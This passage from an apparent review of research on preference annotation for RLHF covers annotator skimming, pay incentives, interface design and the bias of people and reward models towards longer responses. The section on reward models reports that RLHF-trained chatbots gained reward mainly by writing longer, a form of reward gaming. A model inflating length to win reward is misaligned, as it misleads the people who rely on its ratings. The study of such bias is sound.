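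Gold questions can miss skimming if the employer picks the wrong pairs. Liu, Cai and colleagues chose those on which a reward model was most certain, so that annotators couldn't reasonably disagree about the answer. In many such pairs, one response is probably worse from the start, and a skimmer would pass. To test whether people read to the end, an employer needs pairs like the kettle example, in which a serious flaw comes last. A reward model that had learned mainly from openings would be a bad tool for finding them. (Comprehension questions built into the task are another option.)

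In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model annotators who weigh pay against effort when deciding how carefully to work, and a company that sees only the n labels it checks. The company does worse than it would if it could observe quality perfectly. This shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if the company pays a bonus to everyone above a quality threshold, and in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality. Checking 400 labels instead of 100 would cut the shortfall by about 56 per cent with the threshold and 75 per cent with the steady scale. The threshold does worse because checking more labels makes it safer for annotators to aim for work that only just qualifies.

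People can legitimately prefer different responses, so Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead of with an expert. Their model treats carelessness as choosing at random, and the check would catch someone who does that. But an annotator who always judges by the opening paragraph could be perfectly consistent and would pass.

Clearer instructions may be a cheaper way to improve accuracy than bonuses. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label images. Those given precise rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those given a vague standard, while a £3 accuracy bonus on top of £4.50 raised accuracy by only 3 per cent. The group with both rules and a bonus was the most accurate but took 32 per cent longer than the fastest group, and annotators would not be paid for that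 extra time under a piece rate alone.

### Handing the choice to a chatbot

Under the earlier assumptions, asking a chatbot can be worth an annotator's time even when reading isn't. If pasting in the pair takes 20 seconds and improves the chance of passing by the same 10 points, it costs about $0.08 in time and is worth $0.10. The annotator would also have to consider the risk of getting caught.

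Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI to do their tasks vary widely, and they concern survey answers and other written work, not choices between responses. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, July 2026) reported rates from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk, in surveys with 250 people in total. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced its use but did not necessarily improve the data.

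Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers instead of workers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using chatbots. Some of the other 56 may have missed it, and the survey doesn't measure what share of workers use chatbots. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of crowd workers used language models to produce text.

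Other estimates fall between Xu and Malkin's extremes. Stanford GSB reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users admitted to sometimes using chatbots in surveys, and under 10 per cent to using them very frequently. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that put the rate on Mechanical Turk at 16 per cent, far below Xu and Malkin's figure for the same platform. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that nearly half of the respondents in another study pasted in their answers, but people can paste text they wrote themselves.

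These rates may be too high for preference labels, because an annotator who only has to click can choose at random faster than they can consult a chatbot. The temptation to use one is greater when they must also write a justification, as NVIDIA's annotators did. But chatbot use is harder to detect in a bare choice. The researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues most often noticed it from the writing style, which a bare choice lacks, or from unusual speed.

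A chatbot might produce a better label than an annotator who skims, because it processes the whole kettle response, including the last paragraph. But the developer would be recording the chatbot's preference after paying for a person's.

Carelessness may still be the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a 2026 paper by Litman that attributes most bad online data to careless people. But the paper's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, so most came before chatbots were widely available. A trial registered in 2026, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, is designed to test whether pay affects AI use. It randomly assigns 4,000 people to different levels of basic pay and bonus, with or without technical barriers and penalties.

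### Vetted staff and experts paid by the hour

The crowd studies are weak evidence of how often vetted staff skim, because most crowd workers in them did a few minutes' work for someone they would never deal with again, while staff have a job to lose. An expert who earns $60 an hour and expects another 80 hours of work has $4,800 at stake. If one failed audit in 20 leads to dismissal, each failure costs the expert $240 on average. With the same 5 per cent audit rate and 10-point gain as before, reading on is worth $1.20, or 12 times as much as in the first example. That is still less than the $2 that two minutes of the expert's time is worth, so reading on would lose the expert money at a piece rate. It would almost certainly be worthwhile with hourly pay and no quota, because the extra two minutes would be paid.

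Mao and colleagues' results support the idea that hourly pay slows people down and improves their work, but their workers were anonymous and earned eight cents a minute. Better-paid experts may take more pride in getting the answer right, and may gain less from each extra minute if they can judge a response quickly.

People may do less work when they are paid by the hour. Mao and colleagues cite a study of the windscreen company Safelite, where switching from hourly wages to piece rates raised productivity by 44 per cent. However, Safelite had a policy to discourage shoddy work, and a badly fitted windscreen is easier to notice than an unread paragraph. The risk of lower output gives employers a reason to set quotas and time limits for annotators paid by the hour, as some of Google's contractors have done. When the limits are tight, experts paid by the hour face much the same pressure to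 stop reading as crowd workers paid by the piece.

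## How does the annotation screen change what is read?

The design of the screen can change which response annotators choose, but researchers have rarely measured how it changes their reading. Translators mark errors more consistently when they see two translations side by side, and annotators choose slightly more accurately when software splits each response into separate claims. Neither result shows that people read more of the text. Asking annotators to judge every claim makes them look at the whole text, but it could take more than an hour per pair of responses.

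The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls interface design "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied the effect of subtle changes. One exception is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), in which people compared sequences of actions. Changing the interface and the training people received shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying rewards stayed the same.

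### Side by side or one at a time

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge the same machine translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing between two without marking anything. Three translators judged each text.

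| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency in marking shared errors, Chinese to English | 27 per cent | 68 per cent | – |
| Consistency in marking shared errors, English to German | 45 per cent | 79 per cent | – |
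| Ties, Chinese to English | 7 per cent | 17 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Ties, English to German | 7 per cent | 12 per cent | 16 per cent |

Translators who saw one text at a time often marked an error in one translation and missed the same error in the other. When Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from one Chinese-to-English system, they found many accuracy errors that translators had marked only when they saw two translations side by side. Practice may explain some of this difference, since the translators judged single texts in 2023 and pairs in 2024. Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors one text at a time.

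These benefits may be smaller for long chatbot responses. The segments averaged only 32 words in one language pair and 72 in the other, and side-by-side agreement was highest for the shortest third. Two translations of a sentence also line up almost phrase by phrase, so an error in one stands out. Chatbot responses may not line up this way. In the kettle example, the bleach tip has no counterpart in Response 2.

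In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took slightly less time to compare captions than to rate them one at a time, even though comparing gave them about twice as much to read. The paper's explanation is that comparing takes less thought, but reading each caption less carefully would also save time.

PreferRead suggests that the side a response appears on has little effect on which response people choose, even though they look at the two sides differently.

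### Scrolling and formatting

When a response is too long for its box, annotators have to scroll to see the rest. This probably makes the hidden text easier to leave unread, but that is a guess, because Chang and colleagues didn't compare scrolling boxes with fully visible text. Developers can log scrolling to check whether the last paragraph ever appeared on the screen. If it didn't, the annotator can't have read it.

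Annotators can see headings, lists and bold text before they start reading. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied how this formatting relates to 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a score for each chatbot and extra terms for differences in presentation, which separates a response's formatting from its chatbot's general popularity.

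The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature.

| | Feature alone | Allowing for other formatting | Allowing for length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27 per cent | 19 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Headings | 22 per cent | 9 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Lists | 17 per cent | 7 per cent | 2 per cent (not significant) |

If two responses were otherwise equally likely to be chosen, an 11 per cent rise in the odds would give the one with more bold text a 52.6 per cent chance of being chosen. The figures shrink across the table because responses with one of these features tend to have the others, and to be long.

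Varied vocabulary had a stronger link with winning than bold text did, at 17 per cent. People have to read to notice vocabulary, so the votes probably reflect some reading, though not necessarily to the end, because the opening of a response usually shows how varied its vocabulary is. Bold text had a much weaker link with winning in conversations where users had asked several questions before voting. These users may have read more closely, but they chose to continue the conversation, so they may differ from the others in many ways.

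None of this shows that formatting causes people to choose a response. Chang and colleagues randomly instructed chatbots to use bullet points, and including this instruction as an input didn't help their classifier predict workers' choices. That is weak evidence against a large effect, because they had only 695 side-by-side comparisons, and the instruction couldn't help predict a choice if it applied to both responses in a pair. A better test would show the same response with formatting to some annotators and without it to others, while tracking what they read.

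### Several questions and written reasons

Some projects ask annotators for one overall choice, and others ask about qualities such as accuracy and style. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested a similar difference in design with 917 annotators, who labelled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. When both questions were on one screen, annotators labelled 51.6 per cent of tweets offensive and 26.8 per cent hateful. When the questions were on separate screens, they labelled 54.4 to 59.0 per cent offensive and 28.2 to 33.5 per cent hateful, depending on the layout.

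The layout also affected the models that Kern and colleagues trained on the labels. On a test set that combined labels from all five layouts, models trained on single-screen labels classified tweets as offensive or inoffensive with 77.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 per cent for models trained on labels from the other layouts. These figures give equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. Tweets are too short for unread endings to explain much of this difference.

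When a response is long, separate questions might make annotators return to the text, or annotators might answer every question from one overall impression. If there are too many questions, annotators may also skim the questions themselves, a concern that *Much Ado About Time* (2016) raises about people who label videos.

It is also unclear whether requiring a written reason makes annotators read more. An annotator could meet NVIDIA's ten-word minimum by praising the five clear steps in the kettle response without reaching the bleach tip. Annotators would find it harder to skip the second half of each response entirely if they had to quote from it. But they might then give too much weight to what they quoted, or choose the response that was easier to justify.

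### Marking good and bad passages

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators for much more detailed reasons in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in two responses, ticked reasons from a list, then chose the better response and briefly explained why. The responses answered deliberately hard questions about a document, such as a news article or research paper.

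The full task took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9 per cent longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice. Annotators marked 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per response, with about four reasons for each, so a pair required roughly ten highlights and 40 ticks. The extra 36 seconds allow less than a second for each of these actions, so annotators probably saved time elsewhere. Marking passages as they read may have made the final choice quicker. They may also have read less carefully between marks.

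Annotators highlighted about 115,000 words in 1,448 "spans", an average of 79 words each, or about a paragraph. They agreed moderately on which response was better (a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an annotator might still have endorsed someone else's marks.

The researchers turned the marks into training data by having Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that wrote the responses, rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, from first to last. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, with the newer one as the chosen response. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of pairs, and four annotators compared these models on 40 new prompts. The Elo scores below work like chess ratings.

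| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two responses | 1465 |
| Rewrite of the first disliked passage only | 1525 |
| Original response and the complete rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

With a lead of 169 points, the model trained on every step should beat the one trained on plain choices about 73 per cent of the time. The lead could be much smaller, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Using every step gave 1,303 pairs and the other methods gave 277, but when CH-Wang and colleagues cut the steps to 277 pairs, the score fell only to 1620.

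Correcting only the earliest flaw helped less than correcting them all, which suggests that marks later in the response were useful, though the difference could be due to chance. The comparison with plain choices doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the span method also used a model to write better responses for training.

Marking passages doesn't ensure that annotators read the whole response, because they can mark five passages in the first half and stop. The positions of the marks would help reveal this. Marking may also turn the task into a search for faults, since 90 per cent of the marks were dislikes. If so, annotators might favour a bland response over a useful one with more to criticise.

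### Splitting responses into claims

In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a screen that breaks each response into short claims, such as "He has written two short films". GPT-4 writes the claims, using the original words as far as possible. Another model rates how relevant each claim is to the conversation, and the screen shows less relevant ones in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses. Annotators can still read the original text beside the claims.

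In the main experiment, 160 people from Prolific judged five pairs with DxHF and five on an ordinary screen. They were right 66.3 per cent of the time with DxHF and 61.6 per cent without it. Among the 138 people who weren't always completely certain of their choices, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per pair.

"Right" here means matching the label in Anthropic's dataset. If the original annotators had skimmed, a participant who read to the end and noticed a serious flaw could count as wrong. DxHF therefore helped participants match the existing labels more often, but they may not have read more. The researchers also used only ten pairs of responses, all of similar length.

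A follow-up with 36 people tested the grey text and the connecting lines. Accuracy was 66.7 per cent with both features, 65.7 per cent without the lines and 63 per cent without the grey text. Each version had 108 judgements, so the differences are only one and four judgements, too few to show that either feature helps.

Shi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model scored whole responses or separate claims. A version of the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into choices. It multiplies the difference between the two scores by β, which sets how reliably the simulated annotator follows them. At β = 0, the choice is a coin toss. Splitting responses into claims helped most when β was low, which seems to support splitting them for unsure annotators. But the paper's formula adds up the claim scores, although the text describes the result as an average. If the simulation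 used sums, some of the benefit comes from the adding, which widens the gap between the responses. With β = 1, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 for two whole responses give the better one a 52 per cent chance of being chosen. If each response instead has 20 claims, scored 0.7 each in one and 0.6 each in the other, the totals are 14 and 12 and the chance is 88 per cent.

Fading text could introduce its own bias, because a claim can matter without being relevant to the question. A warning never to mix vinegar with bleach doesn't help anyone remove limescale, so the software might fade it. Splitting also separates instructions that are dangerous only together, such as "Use white vinegar" and "add a splash of bleach", which may each look harmless alone. One participant worried that users of DxHF "do not read the text as a whole", and Shi and colleagues say the tool is poorly suited to judging tone, style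 or coherence.

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) went further and had three annotators judge whether each unit of a summary, usually a clause, was faithful to the source. A summary's score was the share of units judged faithful. For comparison, three annotators rated each summary as a whole. The 120 summaries were of science fiction stories and medical papers, and averaged a little over 200 words.

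Scores varied less between annotators when they judged units. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories, and from 14.0 to 7.8 across all the settings. Some of this drop is expected, because averaging many yes-or-no answers smooths out individual mistakes. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

Judging only a random half of the units kept roughly nine in ten pairs of summaries in the same order as judging all of them (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but raised the standard deviation by 30 to 40 per cent. Krishna and colleagues warn that sampling may miss problems in a summary with very few errors. The same risk applies to the kettle response, which has one serious flaw near the end.

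Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source helped annotators find errors. Accuracy was 93 per cent without highlights and 92 per cent with them, even when people had picked the sentences by hand. Computer-chosen highlights raised the median time from 41 to 48 seconds a unit, though they saved time on the first few units. Annotators said they still needed to read the whole source. The highlights did no clear harm, but Krishna and colleagues advise telling annotators not to rely on them alone.

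### Comprehension questions and forced waits

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the latter part of each response, but they didn't test this. An annotator who guessed would pass one four-option question 25 per cent of the time and all three of a set of three 1.6 per cent of the time. But if the response stays on the screen, an annotator can search for each answer without reading the rest.

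Annotators can also learn from the questions which parts of a response matter. If they see a question about what the last paragraph recommends for stubborn deposits, they will read the bleach tip more closely than an ordinary reader would. Showing the questions only after the annotator has chosen a response avoids this on the first pair, but annotators would soon learn to expect questions about endings and might then skip the middle. Someone also has to write the questions, and answering them might add about 30 seconds to each pair.

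A minimum viewing time is easier to set up, though workers often wait it out. Adam Kapelner and Dana Chandler tried two versions in an online survey. One disabled the "continue" button for a while, and the other also faded in the words at 250 a minute. Both improved the answers somewhat, especially the fading text, but more people dropped out. Those dropouts could bias the labels towards the preferences of patient people. Fading in the text would also waste time on pairs with an obvious winner, since 1,500 words would take six minutes to appear.

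A milder approach is to warn only those who go too fast. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017) studied such warnings in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, for people who answer survey questions too quickly to have thought about them. For annotators, the definition of "too fast" would have to depend on the length of the pair of responses.

### AI-written critiques

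A language model can review the whole response and mark the passages an annotator should check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of code. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. Those ratings were unreliable, though the people who gave them may have read every word and still missed the errors.

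The models also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead an annotator into rejecting a good response. Contractors working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer false ones.

Annotators have to trust this kind of help enough to use it, but not so much that they stop checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people judge whether sentences were factually correct. People tended to rely too much on the AI's verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning or with a confidence level. When they saw only search results, or a debate between two sides, they did about as well as they did without help, possibly because they ignored what they were shown.

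Experiments in which people correct AI-drafted annotations have had mixed results. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), the AI's marks cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds, and there was little sign that people accepted them uncritically. The saving per text would be smaller if the AI's marks increased the number of errors marked per text. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators had a weak tendency to leave the AI's errors uncorrected. People with a favourable view of AI did this more, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), AI help saved no time but made annotators more confident.

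For long responses, a critique's omissions may matter as much as its contents. An annotator who would have stopped reading early will probably see the bleach tip if the critique flags it. But if the critique lists three small problems near the start and misses the tip, the annotator has a new reason to think the rest is fine.

### What each design asks for on one pair

Suppose both kettle responses were 750 words long, for a total of 1,500 words. At 238 words a minute, reading both once takes 6.3 minutes. The table adds 40 seconds for choosing between them, and its figures for the other designs are estimates based on the experiments above.

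| Design | What the annotator can't avoid reading | Rough time | What the developer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | Nothing | 7 minutes | One choice |
| Marking passages | The passages they mark | 7.6 minutes | One choice and about ten passages with reasons |
| Claims side by side, as in DxHF | Nothing | 8.7 minutes | One choice |
| A verdict on every claim, as in LongEval | About 150 claims, covering all 1,500 words | 1 hour 44 minutes | About 150 verdicts |

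Annotators are supposed to consider both responses in full in all four designs, and the first three time estimates assume that they do. The DxHF estimate assumes that the extra 18 seconds applies to pairs of about 270 words, the average in PreferRead, and grows in proportion to length. The last row assumes ten words per claim and 41 seconds per verdict, as in LongEval. That verdict time is probably too long for chatbot responses, because LongEval's annotators had to check a source thousands of words long. If each claim took ten seconds, which is a guess, the pair would take 25 minutes.

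If an annotator stops reading before the bleach tip, neither a plain choice nor DxHF shows that they stopped. If annotators mark passages, the last paragraph of Response 1 would be unmarked, but it might also be unmarked if the annotator had read it and seen nothing wrong. Only the design with a verdict on every claim requires the annotator to respond to the tip itself.

Even then, the dangerous response could win. If the bleach tip is the only bad claim among 75, Response 1 scores 98.7 per cent, while Response 2 would score 97.3 per cent if it had two trivial mistakes. To prevent this, the developer would have to let annotators mark a claim as serious enough to decide the choice. Judging a random half of the claims would save half the time, but each annotator would then have only a 50 per cent chance of being asked about the bleach tip. With three annotators and separate random samples,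 there is a one in eight chance that none of them would be asked about it.

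## Why do longer responses win if their endings are skimmed?

Longer responses usually win public chatbot comparisons, even though annotators are more likely to skip text near the end of a response. This is partly because longer responses often contain more useful information, but length also seems to sway people directly. In a 2026 experiment, lawyers chose the better of two legal responses 70 per cent of the time when it was the longer one, and 44 per cent of the time after researchers made the weaker one longer. These studies of length didn't record what people read, so they can't show how much of the preference comes from text nobody looked at.

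### Three possible explanations

The last third of a response can't persuade an annotator who never reads it. The simplest explanation for why long responses still win is that they are better. A chatbot with more knowledge has more to write, and its opening is probably better too, so an annotator who stops early still picks the better response.

Annotators may instead take length and layout as signs of effort or completeness. They can see that one response fills the screen and has headings and lists before they read any of it.

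Annotators may also read parts of both responses and find something useful more often in the longer one. Suppose each paragraph has a 30 per cent chance of containing something the annotator particularly wanted, and the annotator reads half of each response. If a response has ten paragraphs, they read five and have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one useful thing. If it has four, they read two and the chance is 51 per cent. This explanation only works if annotators read more words when a response is longer. If they read two paragraphs of each, the chance is 51 per cent for both.

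| Explanation | If someone adds padding to a response | If annotators read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses are better | No advantage | The preference for longer responses remains |
| Length is a visible cue | An advantage | The preference shrinks |
| Annotators sample the text | Little or no advantage | The preference shrinks, because short responses get a full reading too |

Length can also count against a response. A long answer to a simple question wastes the reader's time, and annotators with a quota have more reason than most readers to mind. How often longer responses win is therefore the net result of several influences.

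### What public votes show

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same starting model. Conference visitors and internet users then asked questions and chose between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72 per cent of 999 decisive votes. It won 57 per cent when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81 per cent when more than 6.7 times as long.

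The researchers had already discarded votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers, so very fast voting can't explain the result. Some of the remaining voters may still have waited without reading.

Some of the short answers were probably just inadequate. A fifth of the lowest-rated chatbot's answers were under 150 characters, or about 25 words. The agents then received the votes and had three more days to improve their chatbots. This chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and it improved more than any other. But chatbots could also do well without longer answers. Another improved substantially while its answers stayed almost the same length, and the best one cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its position.

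On the French site Compar:IA, length mattered most when answers were short. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in length went with 45 per cent higher odds of winning among answers below the median length (691 tokens, or roughly 500 words), but only 6 per cent higher odds among longer ones. This is consistent with short answers leaving out things people need. It is also consistent with people using length as a visible cue, since 200 extra words are easier to notice beside a 200-word answer than beside a 2,000-word one.

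Length may also be more than a visual cue. A response that was longer by one standard deviation had 11 per cent higher odds of winning in conversations with one question and 8 per cent higher odds in those with several, a drop small enough to be chance. The link between bold text and winning was much weaker in conversations with several questions. If people favoured longer responses only because length is easy to see, that link might have weakened in the same way, though the two groups of users may differ in other ways.

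### The same content in more words

Experiments can separate length from content by making a response longer without adding content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them wordier. GPT-4o then rewrote each wordy answer to remove the wordiness, so that both versions were its rewrites. The researchers did the same for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs.

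Reward models and AI judges rated the wordier version higher about 60 per cent of the time. Averaged over the five exaggerated features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model but −0.12 for people. People's mild dislike may not apply equally to every feature.

Lists were an exception. The models chose the version with a list almost nine times in ten, and people chose it about as often. This is better evidence of layout's effect on choices than arena votes are, because the two versions were meant to have the same content. It doesn't show that people judged carelessly, since a list can make an answer easier to use.

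The participants had good reason to read the answers. Each judged no more than three pairs, had to justify every choice, and was paid only if the justification was detailed enough. The questions were also just one sentence long. An annotator on their fortieth long pair might not notice that the extra words add nothing. The rewriting wasn't perfect, either. In the researchers' example, the wordier answer about exercise adds new information by recommending 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day.

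In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) compared padding directly with added information. They made two longer versions of short photograph descriptions. One used more words to give the same information, so that three girls playing a video game became three girls "engaged in the activity of playing a video game together". The other added details, such as the kind of games console. Thirty people each compared 30 pairs of descriptions. When the two longer versions were matched for length, people clearly preferred the one with more information.

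The instructions had warned participants that a long description could contain less information than a short one, and the descriptions took only seconds to read. So the experiment shows that people can discount padding when they read it and know to look for it, but not what they do with a 1,500-word response.

Studies of AI judges provide some further evidence that longer answers can deserve their higher scores. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges gave longer answers to the same question higher scores, because those answers covered more of the points on the marking scheme. But models that habitually wrote more than twice as much as concise models scored no better overall. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier study of AI judges that also attributed the success of longer responses mainly to their extra information.

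### Making the weaker response longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length on practising lawyers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 respond to 30 legal tasks and varied its instructions to produce three levels of quality. The better response was also longer in 99 per cent of pairs, and lawyers chose the better response 67 per cent of the time.

The researchers then asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the better response in each pair and generated a new version of the weaker one, making it longer than the better response by about as many words as it had been shorter. For example, a 1,000-word response that had lost to a 1,500-word one would become a 2,000-word response. The share of choices that went to the better response fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

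Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the original advantage was linked to length. They assumed that being longer helps the better response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, in percentage points, then

win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L

L is half the drop, or 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. About two-thirds of the better responses' lead over chance was therefore linked to length, though this estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent interval from 44 to 94 per cent.

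This measures more than bias, because the new responses weren't just padded. A model that has to write 2,000 words instead of 1,000 may cover more of the legal issues.

Still, the lawyers seem to have used length partly as a cue. In the original comparisons, they chose the better response 64 per cent of the time when the two were closest in length and 66 per cent when they differed by 962 words or more. If the lawyers had valued the extra content, a bigger difference in length should have affected their choices more. Their speed also suggests that they relied on length. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, enough to read about 460 words at an average pace, but in half the pairs the longer response exceeded the shorter one by about 600 words or more. Each lawyer saw every response in two comparisons, so some of the text was already familiar, but many lawyers probably didn't read both responses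 in full.

The RSI Arena votes did depend on the size of the difference. The two results may be compatible, because the arena included plainly incomplete answers of a sentence or two, whereas even the weaker legal responses were attempts at professional work.

None of these experiments tests whether people sample the text. The IFLLM workers preferred responses they had read further into, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it. An experimenter could add 200 words of padding to the end of a response for half the annotators and track everyone's reading. If annotators who never reached the padding still chose that response more often than those shown the unpadded version, they must have been responding to its visible length.

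### When length counts against a response

There is less evidence that people mark long responses down. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared responses in several languages, people's preference for the longer response grew with the difference in length but weakened once the gap passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that the longest responses contained gibberish, because models were then poor at some of the languages, in which case people would have been reacting to bad text rather than length.

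Huang and colleagues saw no such reversal, but their chatbots could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, or about 1,500 words. Annotators may lose patience with responses longer than that, and could then either reject them or skim them and give them credit for being thorough.

### Confident wording

Features other than length can also make a response seem better than it is. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers rated the responses from 1 to 5, and another marked whether they contained particular kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

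The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive responses. Responses that seemed more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The workers did read at least some of the text. In an earlier part of the study, when one response answered a different question, they rated it lower more than 97 per cent of the time. But a reader can often spot an off-topic response from its first line, while finding a factual error takes close reading and some knowledge.

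In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both the confidence and the length of a chatbot's answers. They asked 179 people how likely the answers were to be right. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the chatbot.

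People trusted the answers more when the wording was confident and when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, people would have been more confident in the right one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference that could easily be chance. These texts took half a minute or less to read, so getting annotators to read everything wouldn't necessarily stop length from misleading them.

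Confident wording can be useful if it is accurate. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in cases where the wording matched the chatbot's internal estimate of its own accuracy.

### Length in reward models

A reward model can learn to favour length even if its training labels favour it only slightly. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots with RLHF on three datasets and asked how much of the increase in reward came from longer responses. They sorted responses into narrow length bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. Length can explain little of any improvement within a band, because the responses in it are about equally long.

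| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share of the reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 2 per cent |
| RLCD | Automatically generated pairs | 27 per cent |
| Stack | Votes on a technical question site | 53 per cent |

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. AI judges preferred the resulting WebGPT chatbot to the original in 56 per cent of comparisons, almost as often as they preferred the one trained with the real reward model (58 per cent). The judges may have favoured long responses, so this doesn't prove that the longer responses were as helpful.

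Reward models have changed since then. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics problems, where each had to score a correct solution above an incorrect one. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Reward model | Correct solution was wordy | Correct solution was concise |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 84 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68 per cent | 75 per cent |
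| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71 per cent | 85 per cent |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56 per cent | 81 per cent |

The older model strongly favoured wordy solutions, while the newer ones did better when the correct solution was concise. This may not hold for explanations and advice, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models still tended to prefer wordier answers to general questions. AI judges also disagreed in *Judging the Judges* (2026), which lengthened 50 responses without adding facts. Three favoured the longer versions and Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones.

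Developers can train reward models to favor length less. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected response had been made wordier. Afterwards, the reward models' preferences about wordy answers differed from people's only about three percentage points less often.

### Adjusting votes for length

Instead of changing the labels, researchers can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. The public ranking site Chatbot Arena introduced a method of this kind in 2024, which *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes and Huang and colleagues also use. It begins by measuring the difference in length relative to the total:

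d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

If A has 600 tokens and B has 200, d is 400/800, or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation of d across all the votes gives a standardised difference, z. Suppose the standard deviation is also 0.5, so that z is 1. The method then adds z to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A's chatbot − strength of B's chatbot) + γ × z

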